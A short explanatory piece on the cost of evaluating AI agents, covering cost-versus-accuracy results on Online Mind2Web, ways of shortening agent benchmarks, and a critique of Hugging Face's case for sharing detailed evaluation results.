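Agents that cost more to run don't always score higher. On Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

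According to Hugging Face, researchers have shortened ordinary benchmarks enough to cut their cost by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction it reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from a method that keeps only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%. Selection based on item response theory would also favour these tasks, and finding them requires item-level records from earlier agents.

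Kapoor and colleagues' evaluation cost about $40,000 with one run of each combination, so eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. The project has paused tests of new models to work on reliability, so its records have begun to age too.

Hugging Face argues that sharing detailed results would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests, even if each expensive result were used only twice. Its own figures for agents don't support this, because using each result twice saves half the cost, while shortened tests save between half and about 70%. The argument is stronger for benchmarks in which the agent has to train new models, because nobody has found a general way to shorten those.
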